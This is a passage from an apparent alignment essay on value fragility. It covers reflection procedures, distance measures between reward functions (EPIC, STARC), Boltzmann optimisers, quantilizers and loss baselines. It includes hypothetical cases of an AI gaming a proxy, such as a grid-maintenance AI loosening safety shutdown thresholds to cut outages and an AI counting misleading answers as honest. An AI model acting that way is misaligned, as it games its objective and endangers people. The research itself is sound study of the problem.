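Any procedure for reflection also has to distinguish learning something from merely being influenced. A blow to the head clearly doesn't count as reflection, even if it changes your values. Carlsmith gives two harder cases.

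In one thought experiment, a novel with no falsehoods or direct logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. Should your values on reflection be those you would have after reading it? You might call its effect brainwashing before you read it, but afterwards you would say it had opened your eyes.

The other case is an experience machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it often come to see machine experiences as the highest good because their brains receive such strong reward signals. These signals are the same in kind as those from travel or romantic love. You currently care more about other things, but you know you would change your mind once inside. You might learn how good bliss is, or you might just become addicted.

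Carl Shulman suggested asking whether the method of persuasion would have worked with any content. An orator who could convince you of anything probably isn't giving you insight. But you would also have become attached to a different home town if you had grown up there, and few people consider that manipulation. A novel passes Shulman's test if it persuades through its particular content, but Carlsmith worries that some dangerous ideas persuade this way too.

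Sobel's standard doesn't settle the matter either. A session in the machine gives you a very accurate impression of what the bliss is like, but it also changes you as a judge of it, much as a first kiss does.

These cases can lead to path dependence. Carlsmith describes someone who meets a woman named Suzy, follows her to Delaware, reads the Stoics because she loves them, and starts spending time with libertarians. Meeting someone else might have given them different values. In an idealised version, everyone eventually reads every book, but the order might still matter, because a person who reads an egoist novel first would then read the case for altruism as an egoist.

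### Convergence and vagueness

These problems would matter less if every reasonable procedure, in every order, led to the same values. Carlsmith considers this possible, but his guesses have varied. Replying to a reader of the 2021 essay, he called it an empirical question and guessed that people's reflection would be fairly sensitive to where they started. In 2024, he had a more hopeful hunch about slightly different versions of one person.

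Betting on convergence makes sense only if you have no firm convictions. In that case, if all reflection procedures agree, you would miss out by ignoring them, and if they don't, you lose nothing by following one, because every result is as good as any other. But if you are sure that you want to help others, and an arbitrary order of reading turns you into an egoist, you have lost something you cared about.

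Carlsmith also suggests accepting some indeterminacy. People use the word "bald" without knowing exactly how many hairs it allows. Similarly, your possible idealised selves might disagree about a lot and still have plenty in common. He doubts that many of his would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as they could. If none would, he can safely call brick-eating a mistake for him, even if they disagree about which strange machines to build.

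This tolerance helps less with value fragility, which is about slight differences. If A's possible endpoints differ from each other more than A is supposed to differ from B, it may be impossible to say whether A and B have different values on reflection.

### Testing with several procedures

A tester can find out how much depends on these disputes without resolving them. One practical design is to use several procedures and look for results that hold across all of them.

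Before seeing any results, the tester writes down each procedure in enough detail for somebody else to carry it out, including what information it supplies, how it handles conflicts and when it stops. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel quotes, argued that there is no way to choose between idealisations without considering the results they produce. Fixing the list of procedures in advance prevents the tester from dropping one because its results are unwelcome, and lets critics see which value judgements went into the list. It doesn't refute Ripstein, and the tester's values will still influence which procedures are included.

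Next, the tester runs every procedure many times from the same starting values, changing the order of the material and minor conditions such as the time of day. Researchers can do this thousands of times in computer models of reflective equilibrium, and on a much smaller scale with people who reconsider their moral views. The tester should include disputed influences, such as the egoist novel, in only some runs. Adding an equally skilful novel in favour of altruism would also help. If people adopt the message of whichever novel they read first, the result depends on the order, which is a reason to distrust it under Shulman's test.

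The tester then reports all the endpoints, because an average could be misleading. If half the runs end in egoism and half in complete self-sacrifice, the average is a moderate view that no run produced. Only preferences that are the same in every run count as determinate.

Suppose each person reflects once under every combination of three procedures, four orders and five sets of starting conditions, for a total of 60 runs. Carlsmith's Denny is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows that donating the money would be expected to save several lives. If he prefers the donation at the end of all 60 runs, that preference is determinate. If he prefers the world with galaxy Joe's machines to the world with the puppies in 35 runs, and the reverse in the other 25, he has no determinate preference between them.

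Under the strict requirement that every run agree, adding a procedure can remove determinate preferences but never create them. A tester who included brainwashing could therefore make almost every preference indeterminate, so the tester needs to justify each procedure. The tester could also report which preferences hold in at least 90% of runs, or 54 out of 60.

The spread of endpoints also helps the tester interpret differences between people. Suppose A and B finish 0.05 apart when they go through the same procedure in the same order, but A typically finishes 0.08 from his own earlier result when the order changes. Changing the order then moves the endpoint more than switching from A to B does. The tester could also vary how long the reflection lasts. If the endpoints move closer together as people think for longer, that is some evidence of convergence, although it doesn't show that they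 would ever meet.

To test fragility itself, the tester can take the best future according to each of A's endpoints and score it by each of B's, which makes 3,600 pairs. If B loses most of the achievable value in every pair, the result doesn't depend on which of these procedures anyone prefers. The tester can also compare A's endpoints with each other this way. If the best future according to one is nearly worthless according to another, fragility arises within a single person, and someone trying to build a machine with exactly A's values on reflection would have no single target.

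This design does not show that any endpoint has authority. The results could agree because all the procedures share a bias, or because every run included the same persuasive but mistaken argument. When a friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self and the procedure that produced it. If all 60 runs ended with Voldemort's values, the tester would report a determinate result, but the friend would still have to decide whether to accept it.

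## Measuring how different two sets of values are

To report that A and B finish their reflection 0.05 apart, a tester needs a way to measure the distance between two sets of values, and the choice of measure can decide the result. Suppose two voters agree on 99 issues out of 100 but disagree on whether to start a nuclear war. Few people would call their difference slight, but the distance is small if the tester counts disagreements and enormous if the tester looks at the most serious one.

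### Putting values on a common scale

Suppose the gardener's sister also multiplies the area of the beds by the area of the paths, but then doubles the result and adds 100. An even split scores 2,500 for the gardener and 5,100 for her sister. Their scores are 2,600 apart, yet they would choose the same layout from any set of options. They would also make the same choices between gambles, such as a coin toss between two layouts.

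Two value functions *u* and *v* give the same preferences between all gambles exactly when *v* = *au* + *b* for some positive number *a*. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Comparing raw scores can therefore make equivalent values look different. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that it can also make opposite values look alike. If you multiply a value function by a millionth and by minus a millionth, the two results are almost equal everywhere but rank every pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

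A tester therefore has to standardise both functions before comparing them. One option is to set each agent's worst available outcome to 0 and the best to 1. Another is to subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation. The 0-to-1 scale is very sensitive to extremes. If A and B both dread one outcome a million times more than they care about anything else, all the other outcomes score within a millionth of 1, and the two agents look alike whatever else they disagree about.

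*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses a calibrated scale in one of its models, where 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 is the best, whether or not either is available. This allows two agents' values to be compared directly, but someone first has to match one agent's scale to the other's.

### Fragile under which distance?

Turner argued that nobody can say whether values are fragile without specifying the dynamics. Wentworth wanted to keep the dynamics out of the question as far as possible, so he suggested asking under which distance measures human values are fragile. People could study that once and reuse the answer, choosing the measure that fits their forecast. If a single machine takes over quickly, the relevant distance probably depends on which outcomes the machine treats as similar. In an economy run by competing AI companies,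 outcomes with similar profits might count as close.

The machine's own concepts matter because things that are far apart in human concepts may be close together in a neural network's representation, and the reverse. For example, a network that mostly encodes shape and colour might represent a happy child and a lifelike doll as nearly the same. An error that is small in the network's representation could then be disastrous for people. Wentworth allowed that values might not be very fragile under a distance based on human concepts. But nobody knows how to write that distance down, and he said that values are fragile under many mathematically simple distances.

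Turner doubted that the dynamics could be left out entirely. In the version they settled on, the machine picks the reachable world that scores highest on its value function *u′*, and the question is whether that world is also close to the best reachable one according to *u*. The dynamics matter only because they determine which worlds are reachable.

Wentworth also sketched a criterion for fragility, based on how sharply a value function curves at its peak. Near the best outcome, the loss from moving a distance *d* in some direction is roughly ½*hd*², where *h* is the curvature in that direction. (With many directions, the curvatures to check are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, with their signs reversed.) If the machine can change the world only in directions where *h* is close to zero, any outcome it reaches near the peak will be almost as good as the best. If it can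 also move in directions where *h* is large, errors that shift its preferred outcome in those directions cause large losses.

The gardener's score already has a steep direction, the area of the beds. With *b* square metres of beds, her score is 2,500 − (*b* − 50)², so *h* is 2. Suppose she also cares very slightly about how red the flowers are. She rates redness from 0 to 100 and deducts 0.01(*c* − 50)² points for a redness of *c*, so *h* is only 0.02 in that direction. Beds that are 10 square metres too large lower her score by 100 points, while flowers that are 10 units too red lower it by 1. If the beds are already in place, and the contractor can choose only the colour, he can't lower her score by more than 25 points.

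This criterion measures the contractor's error by how far his favourite garden is from hers. Measuring the error in his value function instead can reverse the conclusion. Suppose he has exactly her values, plus a bonus of half a point for every square metre of beds. He will make the beds 0.25 square metres too large, which lowers the garden's value to her by about 0.06 points. If the bonus is instead half a point for every unit of redness, he will make the garden 25 units too red, because her weak preference about colour does little to offset the bonus, and this lowers its value to her by 6.25 points. An error about colour, the flat direction, is therefore safer than an equal error about bed size when we measure the distance between favourite gardens, but more dangerous when we measure the difference between value functions.

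Wentworth said his model had many problems. One obvious problem is that it covers only outcomes near the peak, while arguments for fragility are mostly about a machine that finds a completely different outcome.

### A world of 1,000 outcomes

Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where a machine controls two switches. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9 to the humans. Making one train turn is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which train it is, and a crash is worth 0. The machine assigns the same values to every outcome except the crash, which it rates at 1.

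A larger world might have 1,000 possible outcomes, with 250 at each of those four values. The machine's value function, the proxy, is the same as the humans' except that it rates one of the worthless outcomes at 1. The outcome that the proxy rates highest is therefore one of the worst by human standards. How far apart are the two value functions?

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of outcomes that they rate differently | 0.1% |
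| Share of pairs of outcomes that they compare differently | 0.2% |
| Correlation between their ratings | 0.996 |
| Largest disagreement about any outcome | 1 |

The share of outcomes on which the two functions disagree depends on the scale. The humans' best outcome is worth 0.9 and the proxy's is worth 1. Rescaling the humans' values so that their best outcome is also worth 1 changes all their ratings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two functions then disagree about 751 outcomes out of 1,000. Cross and colleagues avoid this in another of their models by counting only disagreements above a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.15, the share is 0.1% on either scale.

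Comparing pairs of outcomes avoids the scale problem. The misrated outcome belongs to 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs, and the proxy reverses the humans' preference or breaks a tie in all 999. But this measure doesn't account for the strength of preferences, so reversing the order of two outcomes rated 0.9 and 0.89 counts as much as reversing the order of two rated 0.9 and 0.

Correlation accounts for the strength of preferences, and rescaling the functions doesn't affect it. It is 1 for functions with identical preferences and −1 for functions with opposite ones. The correlation here is 0.996 because a single outcome has little effect on an average over 1,000.

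The largest disagreement is the only measure in the table that gives any warning, and it also puts an upper bound on the loss. If two functions never differ by more than *ε*, a machine that optimises one of them loses at most 2*ε* by the standard of the other, because it can overrate the outcome it chooses by at most *ε* and underrate the best one by at most *ε*. But this measure can exaggerate the danger. If the proxy had instead rated one of the excellent outcomes at 0, the largest disagreement would be 0.9, yet it would do no harm because 249 equally good outcomes would be left.

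### EPIC and STARC

Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed more elaborate distance measures. In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a machine points for each step it takes, and the machine searches by trial and error for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most points in total.

Two reward functions can also differ at every step and still have the same best policy. Suppose you add a reward for every metre a robot climbs and subtract the same amount for every metre it descends. On a round trip, these changes cancel out. This kind of adjustment, called potential shaping, never changes which policy is best, so a sensible distance should not count it as a difference.

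*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that does this. EPIC first adjusts each step's reward by the average rewards available in the states before and after the step, which cancels any shaping. It then takes the correlation *ρ* between the two adjusted functions over a chosen mix of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − *ρ*)/2), so it is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. In the 1,000-outcome world, the EPIC distance is about 0.047 if each outcome is an action and all have equal weight.

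Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC limits regret, which is how much the judge loses when a machine optimises the wrong reward. But the limit also depends on how often the optimised machine takes a step compared with how often that step appears in the coverage distribution. In the 1,000-outcome world, the machine always picks an outcome with a weight of only one in 1,000, so the theorem's limit is hundreds of times larger than the largest possible loss.

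They also tested this weakness with a reward function called Mirage, in a task where an agent had to find its way around a wall to a goal. Mirage was identical to the true reward except near a distant spot on the opposite side of the wall from the agent, where it gave more reward than at the goal. When the coverage came from random movements, which rarely reached that spot, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward. A reward learned from comparisons between attempts was four times as far away, at 0.069. Yet agents trained on the learned reward scored −5.57 on average, close to the −5.19 of agents trained on the true reward, while those trained on Mirage scored −30.4. When the researchers mixed random movements with an expert's, the coverage included the spot more often and Mirage's distance from the true reward rose to 0.397.

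STARC, the family of distances that Skalse and colleagues proposed, also takes the environment into account. It removes shaping and any differences that can't affect the expected reward in that environment, divides each function by its size, and measures how far apart the results are. Let *J*(*π*) be the expected total reward of policy *π* by the judge's standard, and let *d* be the STARC distance between the judge's reward function and the proxy. If the proxy rates *π*₂ at least as highly as *π*₁, then

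*J*(*π*₁) − *J*(*π*₂) ≤ *U* × (max *J* − min *J*) × *d*,

where *U* is a constant for that environment. So switching to a policy that the proxy prefers can cost the judge only a limited share of the range between the best and worst policies. There is also a lower bound. For some pair of policies like this, the loss is at least *L* × (max *J* − min *J*) × *d*, where *L* is another positive constant. EPIC guarantees neither of these bounds. Skalse and colleagues also proved that any two distances that do guarantee both can differ by at most a constant factor in either direction, and they call their work "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between rewards.

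The STARC paper's main experiment compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, while a comparable version of STARC reached 0.856. Estimates in larger environments are less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9 instead of zero. The researchers attribute this error to sampling noise and note that the estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order.

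The constants matter a great deal for value fragility. In the 1,000-outcome world, the comparable version of STARC gives a distance of about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 2. The machine makes the humans lose everything, so *U* must be at least 11. In a world with a million outcomes in the same proportions and one misrated outcome, the distance would be about 0.003, and *U* would have to be at least 340. The theorem holds in both worlds, but a small distance of this kind guarantees less in a larger world.

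The lower bound also needs careful interpretation, because it covers all policies, including ones that no strong optimiser would choose. Gleave and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers A to B and B to C, and a machine that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Any STARC distance between these preferences is above zero, but the machine still goes to A. It causes a loss only if A becomes unavailable, because it then goes to C, the person's worst option.

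### How a distance can assume the answer

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses a "best-response distance", which measures how much true reward an agent loses by taking the action that looks best under an estimated reward instead of the action that is best. This is useful for judging whether an estimate is good enough to act on, but it would be a bad way to define "slightly different" in a claim about fragility. Two value functions would count as close only if optimising one gave good results by the other, so the fragility claim would be false by definition. In the 1,000-outcome world, the best-response distance is 0.9, the largest possible, so a defender of robust values could say that the proxy was more than slightly wrong.

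Some versions of STARC come close to this. If you put both functions on a 0-to-1 scale and use their largest disagreement as the distance, the 2*ε* guarantee applies. When the distance is less than 0.25, optimizing one function loses less than half the value achievable under the other. Defining a distance of 0.1 as slight and a loss of more than half as serious therefore rules out fragility, whatever the actual values are.

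Distances that average over outcomes have the opposite problem. In a large world, a machine's ratings can be wrong about one terrible outcome and still almost match the humans' ratings on average. This almost guarantees that some slightly different value function is disastrous, and Cross and colleagues prove results like this for several types of world. But we can learn little from this about typical errors. Suppose you pick one of the 1,000 outcomes at random and give it a random rating between 0 and 1. There is a 10% chance that the new rating is above 0.9, which would make that outcome the machine's favourite. Since a quarter of the outcomes are worthless, the machine would end up with a worthless outcome only 2.5% of the time.

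### Choosing a distance for independent reasons

A better distance would be one that a tester could justify without knowing how much value an optimiser would lose. For example, it could be based on how hard it is to tell two agents apart, which matters to anyone who has to inspect a machine before releasing it. An inspector who checks outcomes at random in the 1,000-outcome world, without repeating any, needs 500 checks for an even chance of finding the misrated one.

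Alternatively, the distance could reflect how the difference arose. A developer could train the same machine several times on the same data in different random orders, and use the typical gap between the resulting value functions as the unit. For people, the unit could be the gap between one person's answers a month apart, or between two siblings' answers. Such units would suit Carlsmith's worry about friends and family, because we could then check whether the differences that matter are as small as the ones people already live with.

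One way to measure the difference between two sets of values, based on Yudkowsky's example of a mutated 1,000-byte specification, is to count how many bytes differ. But the count depends on the language of the specification, and in some languages a single byte could turn "maximise" into "minimise". Cross and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with predicting which proxies training would produce. You can make any given value function look simple or complicated by changing the language in which you describe it, so the natural assumption that simpler functions are more likely can give different predictions in different languages.

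Whichever distance the tester picks, they should fix it in advance, check that harmless rescaling doesn't change it, and say which outcomes go into any average. They can then plot the loss against the distance and measure fragility by how steeply the curve rises. It also makes sense to report the largest known disagreement next to the average, because a pair with a tiny average and a huge maximum, like Mirage and the true reward, needs a closer look.

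### Values that don't fit a value function

All of these distances except the comparison of pairs need numbers for each outcome or step. Francene's circular holiday preferences (New York over San Francisco, San Francisco over Los Angeles, and Los Angeles over New York) don't provide these numbers. A tester can still compare her with other people pair by pair. For example, someone who ranks New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles third differs from her on one pair out of three.

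But two other rankings are equally close to her preferences, and each of the three has a different city at the top, so the smallest repair doesn't determine where she should go. A tester could keep all three rankings, measure the distance from each to B's values, and report the range. This also works for someone whose reflection leads to different values on different runs. Watching Francene for longer might not help. Cross and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone doesn't reveal an irrational agent's preferences.

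Other values are coherent but aren't about outcomes. Two people might agree about how good every possible future would be, although one of them would never lie to bring one about. Any distance between their ratings would be zero, even though they would act differently. To capture the difference, the tester could count a future reached by lying as a separate outcome, or use a reward function that deducts points for the act itself, as EPIC and STARC both allow. The description would also have to record who lies, because some people would refuse to lie even to stop five others from lying.

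An absolute ban is harder to represent. If no amount of good could justify a lie, no finite penalty for lying is large enough, and a huge penalty leaves only a tiny part of the scale for everything else the person cares about. It's better to report separately how often A and B disagree about what is permitted and how much they differ on the options both would allow.

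## Specifying the optimisation and the loss

A tester who has fixed a distance must still decide how hard the machine will optimise and how to measure what people lose. In the 1,000-outcome world, the machine chose the one worthless outcome that it overrated, because it always took the outcome it rated highest. A weaker optimiser with the same proxy would usually do people a lot of good.

### A definition of an optimiser

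Cross and colleagues treat optimisation as a shift in probability. Before the machine acts, every possible outcome has some chance of happening, and the machine moves probability towards outcomes that its value function *g* rates highly. An optimiser Ω is any rule that takes a power *k* (zero or more), a value function *g* and a starting distribution *p*, and returns a new distribution Ωₖ(*g*, *p*). Write Eₖ for an average over that new distribution, and sup *g* for the highest level that *g* can reach or approach. The rule has to meet four conditions:

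- With no power, nothing changes: Ω₀(*g*, *p*) = *p*.
- More power never lowers the expected value of *g*: if *j* < *k*, then Eⱼ[*g*] ≤ Eₖ[*g*].
- As *k* grows without limit, the probability that *g*(*x*) > *M* approaches 1, for every *M* below sup *g*.
- As *k* grows without limit, Eₖ[*g*] approaches sup *g*.

The last two conditions are equivalent for bounded value functions, but they differ when value has no upper limit. In that case, the third condition rules out an optimiser that raises expected value forever by putting a tiny probability on better and better outcomes while leaving nearly all the probability on worthless ones.

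The paper's main example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which for a finite world is

Ωₖ(*g*, *p*)(*x*) = *p*(*x*) exp(*k g*(*x*)) / Σ *p*(*y*) exp(*k g*(*y*)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes *y*. It moves probability smoothly towards higher-rated outcomes and never quite rules anything out. A rule that jumps to one of the machine's favourite outcomes as soon as *k* is above zero also counts as an optimiser.

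### Harm under every optimiser

Let *f* be the humans' value function, and let η be a level of human value below the best available. Cross and colleagues call *g* η-catastrophic for *f* when, for every starting distribution and every optimiser,

lim sup Eₖ[*f*] ≤ η as *k* → ∞.

The "lim sup" is the highest level that expected human value keeps returning to as power grows. If η is the worst level possible, *g* is simply catastrophic. In the limit, people lose at least sup *f* − η compared with the best outcome. (The paper calls this the maximum regret, but η is a ceiling on human value, so it is really the minimum.)

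This definition is strong because it requires harm under every optimiser. Suppose the proxy in the 1,000-outcome world also gave a rating of 1 to one of the excellent outcomes, which are worth 0.9 to the humans. Two outcomes, one excellent and one worthless, would then tie for the highest rating. One optimiser could always choose the excellent outcome, and another could always choose the worthless one. The Boltzmann optimiser, starting from equal probabilities, would end up with an even chance of each. Because one optimiser delivers the best outcome available, this proxy isn't η-catastrophic for any η, although using it could still lead to the worthless outcome.

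If a proxy is η-catastrophic, choosing a different optimiser wouldn't save people, but a proxy that isn't η-catastrophic may still be dangerous. The definition also covers only the limit of unlimited power, so it doesn't specify how much power the machine needs before the harm starts.

### Turning up the power

The original proxy's one error leads to catastrophe in the 1,000-outcome world when the proxy is fully optimised. The table shows the results as optimisation increases towards that point, assuming all outcomes start out equally likely and the machine is a Boltzmann optimiser.

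| Power *k* | Expected value by the proxy | Expected true value | Chance of the misrated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.605 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.874 | 0.865 | 0.9% |
| 15.5 | 0.893 | 0.875 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 0.899 | 0.871 | 2.8% |
| 30 | 0.907 | 0.833 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 0.937 | 0.565 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.010 | 99% |

True value peaks at a power of about 15.5 and then collapses. At a power of *k*, the misrated outcome is exp(0.1*k*) times as likely as any one of the 250 excellent outcomes. At the peak, it is only about five times as likely, so it has little effect. At a power of about 55, it becomes as likely as all 250 together. Even with a million outcomes in the same proportions, and still one error, the power needed for this rises only to about 124.

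Someone who tested this machine at powers of 1 and 10 would see it improve. They could not detect the collapse from the proxy's score, because the score keeps rising throughout. Repeating the test might not help much, since 50 independent runs at a power of 10 have a 62% chance of never producing the misrated outcome.

The same thing can happen with a less extreme error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a text generator with three possible outputs, which it produces 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across the generator's ordinary output, higher scores go with more acceptable text, and average acceptability is 0.743. A Boltzmann optimiser would raise the average to about 0.86 at a power of around 30. With more power, the optimiser would shift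 towards the rare third output, and average acceptability would fall to 0.4.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer ranks the options in a base distribution by the proxy, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, suggests weighting each action in the base distribution by how likely a person would be to take it. The proxy then pushes the machine towards good results, and the base distribution keeps it away from bizarre ways of getting them.

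In the 1,000-outcome world, the top 10% by the proxy contains 99 excellent outcomes and the worthless one, so the expected true value is 0.891. Taking the top 1% gives 0.81, and taking only the top outcome gives zero.

A quantilizer never picks an option more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the guarantee that Taylor derived from this. If the proxy never underrates an option, and overrates options by *c* on average across the base distribution, then

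expected true value ≥ expected proxy value − *c*/*q*.

The proxy here overrates one outcome in 1,000 by 1, so *c* is 0.001. The top 10% has an average proxy value of 0.901, and subtracting 0.001/0.1 gives exactly 0.891. Taylor also showed that, for errors of this kind, some quantilizer has a guarantee at least as good as that of any given strategy that chooses only from options in the base distribution. The best *q* depends on the case. Here the top 25% has a slightly better guarantee than the top 10%, at about 0.896.

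The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and it can weaken when the machine acts repeatedly. Suppose a harmful plan takes five steps, and the base distribution would take each with a probability of 1 in 100. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that chose each step separately could take each with a probability of 1 in 10, making the whole plan 100,000 times more likely instead of ten times. Quantilizing also doesn't help if everything the proxy rates highly is harmful. Carey shows that if the proxy may underrate options without limit, only pure imitation of the base distribution keeps a guarantee.

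Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, while the true score depended on how long it kept going and how far it got. Quantilizers beat full optimisers on true score in all three tasks, but only the robot quantilizer that used the top 1% clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

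Someone also has to choose *q*. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes basing *q* on how well the machine knows the utility function, so that the machine optimises less in unfamiliar situations. This would help in the 1,000-outcome world if the machine could tell that its rating of the worthless outcome was unreliable.

### What "extreme" means

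The power *k* has no natural unit. If the machine rated outcomes from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, its preferences would be the same, but the peak would come at *k* = 0.155 instead of 15.5. A claim about extreme optimisation therefore needs a measure that doesn't depend on the rating scale.

One way to measure optimisation is by the fraction of candidates that survive selection, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) does. As this fraction shrinks towards zero, optimisation may keep helping, become useless or do harm. In the paper's settings, which of these happens depends on whether extreme values are more common in the true goal or in the proxy's errors.

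The tester can also measure optimisation in bits, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Keeping the best half of a set of equally likely options takes one bit, and keeping the best tenth takes about 3.3. The Boltzmann optimiser also reaches 3.3 bits at a power of about 45.4, but its expected true value is then only 0.65, compared with 0.891 for the quantilizer. Since two optimisers with the same number of bits can do very different amounts of damage, the tester should report the optimisation method as well as the number of bits.

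In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a machine that maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from a set of policies chosen without any knowledge of the world or of human values. The solution is the Boltzmann formula applied to policies, with λ as the power. They prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that however little information about human values a proxy may contain, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero together do better than any uninformed policy. The proof assumes that some uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The law doesn't imply that every proxy has a safe λ, or that anyone would know what it was.

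Carlsmith considers measuring optimisation by how much of its potential utility an agent gets, so that the extreme part might be the move from 90% to 99.9999%. He wonders whether competition between agents might make the future less fragile by keeping them all below 90%, but has trouble thinking of a compelling example. The 1,000-outcome world behaves a bit like this, since the peak comes when the proxy is at 89% of its maximum, but that is because every outcome except the worthless one has a proxy value of at most 0.9.

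### Whether mild optimisation is enough

Carlsmith asks whether fragility needs extreme optimisation. Even a mild effort to make paperclips produces very little that people value. But the goal of making paperclips is very different from human values, so the example is weak evidence about goals that differ only slightly from them.

Carlsmith's better test is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has slightly odd concepts of all three. It might, for example, count a technically true but misleading answer as honest. For most requests it would probably behave like an AI with the ordinary concepts, and Carlsmith finds it much less clear how much optimisation, and in what contexts, would make the two diverge radically. He says the same about average and total utilitarianism, which rank outcomes by average and by total welfare. Mild optimisation, or a search through a restricted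 set of options, can leave the behaviour of similar agents correlated. He therefore thinks the optimisation must be somewhat extreme to break the correlation, but leaves open how extreme, and how that varies with the difference in values.

The 1,000-outcome world illustrates how the answer could vary. If the proxy gives one worthless outcome a rating of 1, the Boltzmann optimiser leaves people worse off than no optimisation once its power exceeds about 53. If the proxy gives 50 worthless outcomes that rating, the threshold falls to about 14. If it ranks all the outcomes in the opposite order from the humans, any power above zero makes things worse.

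Some people might hope that even a superintelligence could optimise only mildly. Carlsmith notes that the standard story treats intense optimisation as what having values looks like in a very capable agent, and he isn't sure this is right. He also asks why anyone would want mild optimisation. If your values are correct, a less optimised future is by definition worse, so it's odd to want one, except perhaps because you're uncertain about your values.

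### What the machine can reach and what it values

Limiting the feasible set can have much the same effect as limiting power. Suppose the machine always picks the outcome it rates highest, but can reach only ten of the 1,000, chosen at random. There is a 1% chance that these include the misrated one, and the expected true value is about 0.88. If the machine can reach 500 outcomes, the expected value drops to 0.45. A tester who finds good results in a small simulated environment has tested only a small feasible set, even if the machine optimised as hard as it could.

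The tester also has to specify how value grows with resources. Suppose an optimiser leaves 1% of the universe's resources for the things the judge cares about. If the judge's values are linear in resources, the judge loses 99% of the achievable value. But if a tiny share is enough for nearly everything the judge wants, the loss is much smaller. For example, if a share *r* is worth *r*/(*r* + 0.0001), the judge keeps about 99% of the achievable value. This holds only if the optimiser leaves that 1%. An optimiser with several goals may use most of its resources on whichever goal is hardest to satisfy, and take the last 1% too.

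Marklund and colleagues restrict their analysis to objectives that score only outcomes, and contrast them with objectives that evaluate the machine's actions directly, as rules do. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that motivations of the second kind can tolerate more error. A machine with a rule against lying only checks whether each action is a lie, so it has no total number of lies to minimise. Its concept of lying only has to be accurate enough in the dangerous cases it actually meets.

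Rules do less to protect people from a machine that follows them but also optimises hard for some outcome, because it will search for the nearest harmful option the rules don't cover. Suppose the proxy gives ten worthless outcomes a rating of 1, and a rule blocks nine of them. A machine that picks the highest-rated remaining outcome will choose the tenth, so the rule achieves nothing. For a quantilizer taking the top 10%, the same rule raises the expected true value from 0.81 to about 0.89.

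### Where zero lies

The last choice is what to measure the loss against. Suppose that, by the judge's values, human extinction is worth 0, a future that carries on much like today is worth 0.3, and the best feasible future is worth 1. A machine with slightly different values produces a future worth 0.6. The tester has decided to call the judge's values fragile if more than half of the achievable value is lost.

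If zero is set at extinction, the judge has lost 0.4 out of 1, or 40%, so the values count as not fragile. If zero is set at the present, only 0.7 could be gained, so the same loss is 57% and the values count as fragile. Only the choice of zero has changed; the future and everyone's opinion of it are the same in both cases.

Marklund and colleagues use the present as a reference point in a different way. They define contemporary value as the highest expected value that a policy can achieve without any information about the world or the designer's values. Their example is an untrained humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there, so the world stays roughly as it was. Their other reference point, primordial value, is the value people can expect from a highly capable machine that optimises an arbitrary goal. It is usually much lower, because such a machine might rearrange the world into something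 unrecognisable. A catastrophe is any result below a threshold that the tester sets between the two.

For an AI that maintains the software for an energy grid, contemporary value is the value of the grid as people run it now. If the AI is told to reduce outages and does so by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, a serious blackout could push the value well below that level. A future slightly better than the present could never count as a catastrophe by this standard. But if that future achieved only a thousandth of what was possible, someone who measures loss against the best feasible future would call it a disaster.

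An empty world is also a poor choice of zero point for a judge who mainly wants to prevent suffering. Suppose this judge values the worst future at −1, an empty world at 0 and the best feasible future at 0.01. A universe of paperclips with a trace of suffering, valued at −0.01, then loses 200% of the distance between the empty world and the best feasible future, but only about 2% of the distance between the worst future and the best feasible one. A tester can let readers choose their own scale by publishing the judge's values for the worst future, an empty world, the present, the best feasible future and the future that the machine produced.

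## What theorems prove about small errors in values

Several researchers have proved theorems about machines that fully optimise slightly wrong values, and the results depend heavily on the kind of error. A machine that ignores beauty behaves differently from one that values it a bit too little, and both behave differently from one that misjudges only a single strange outcome.

### Leaving something out

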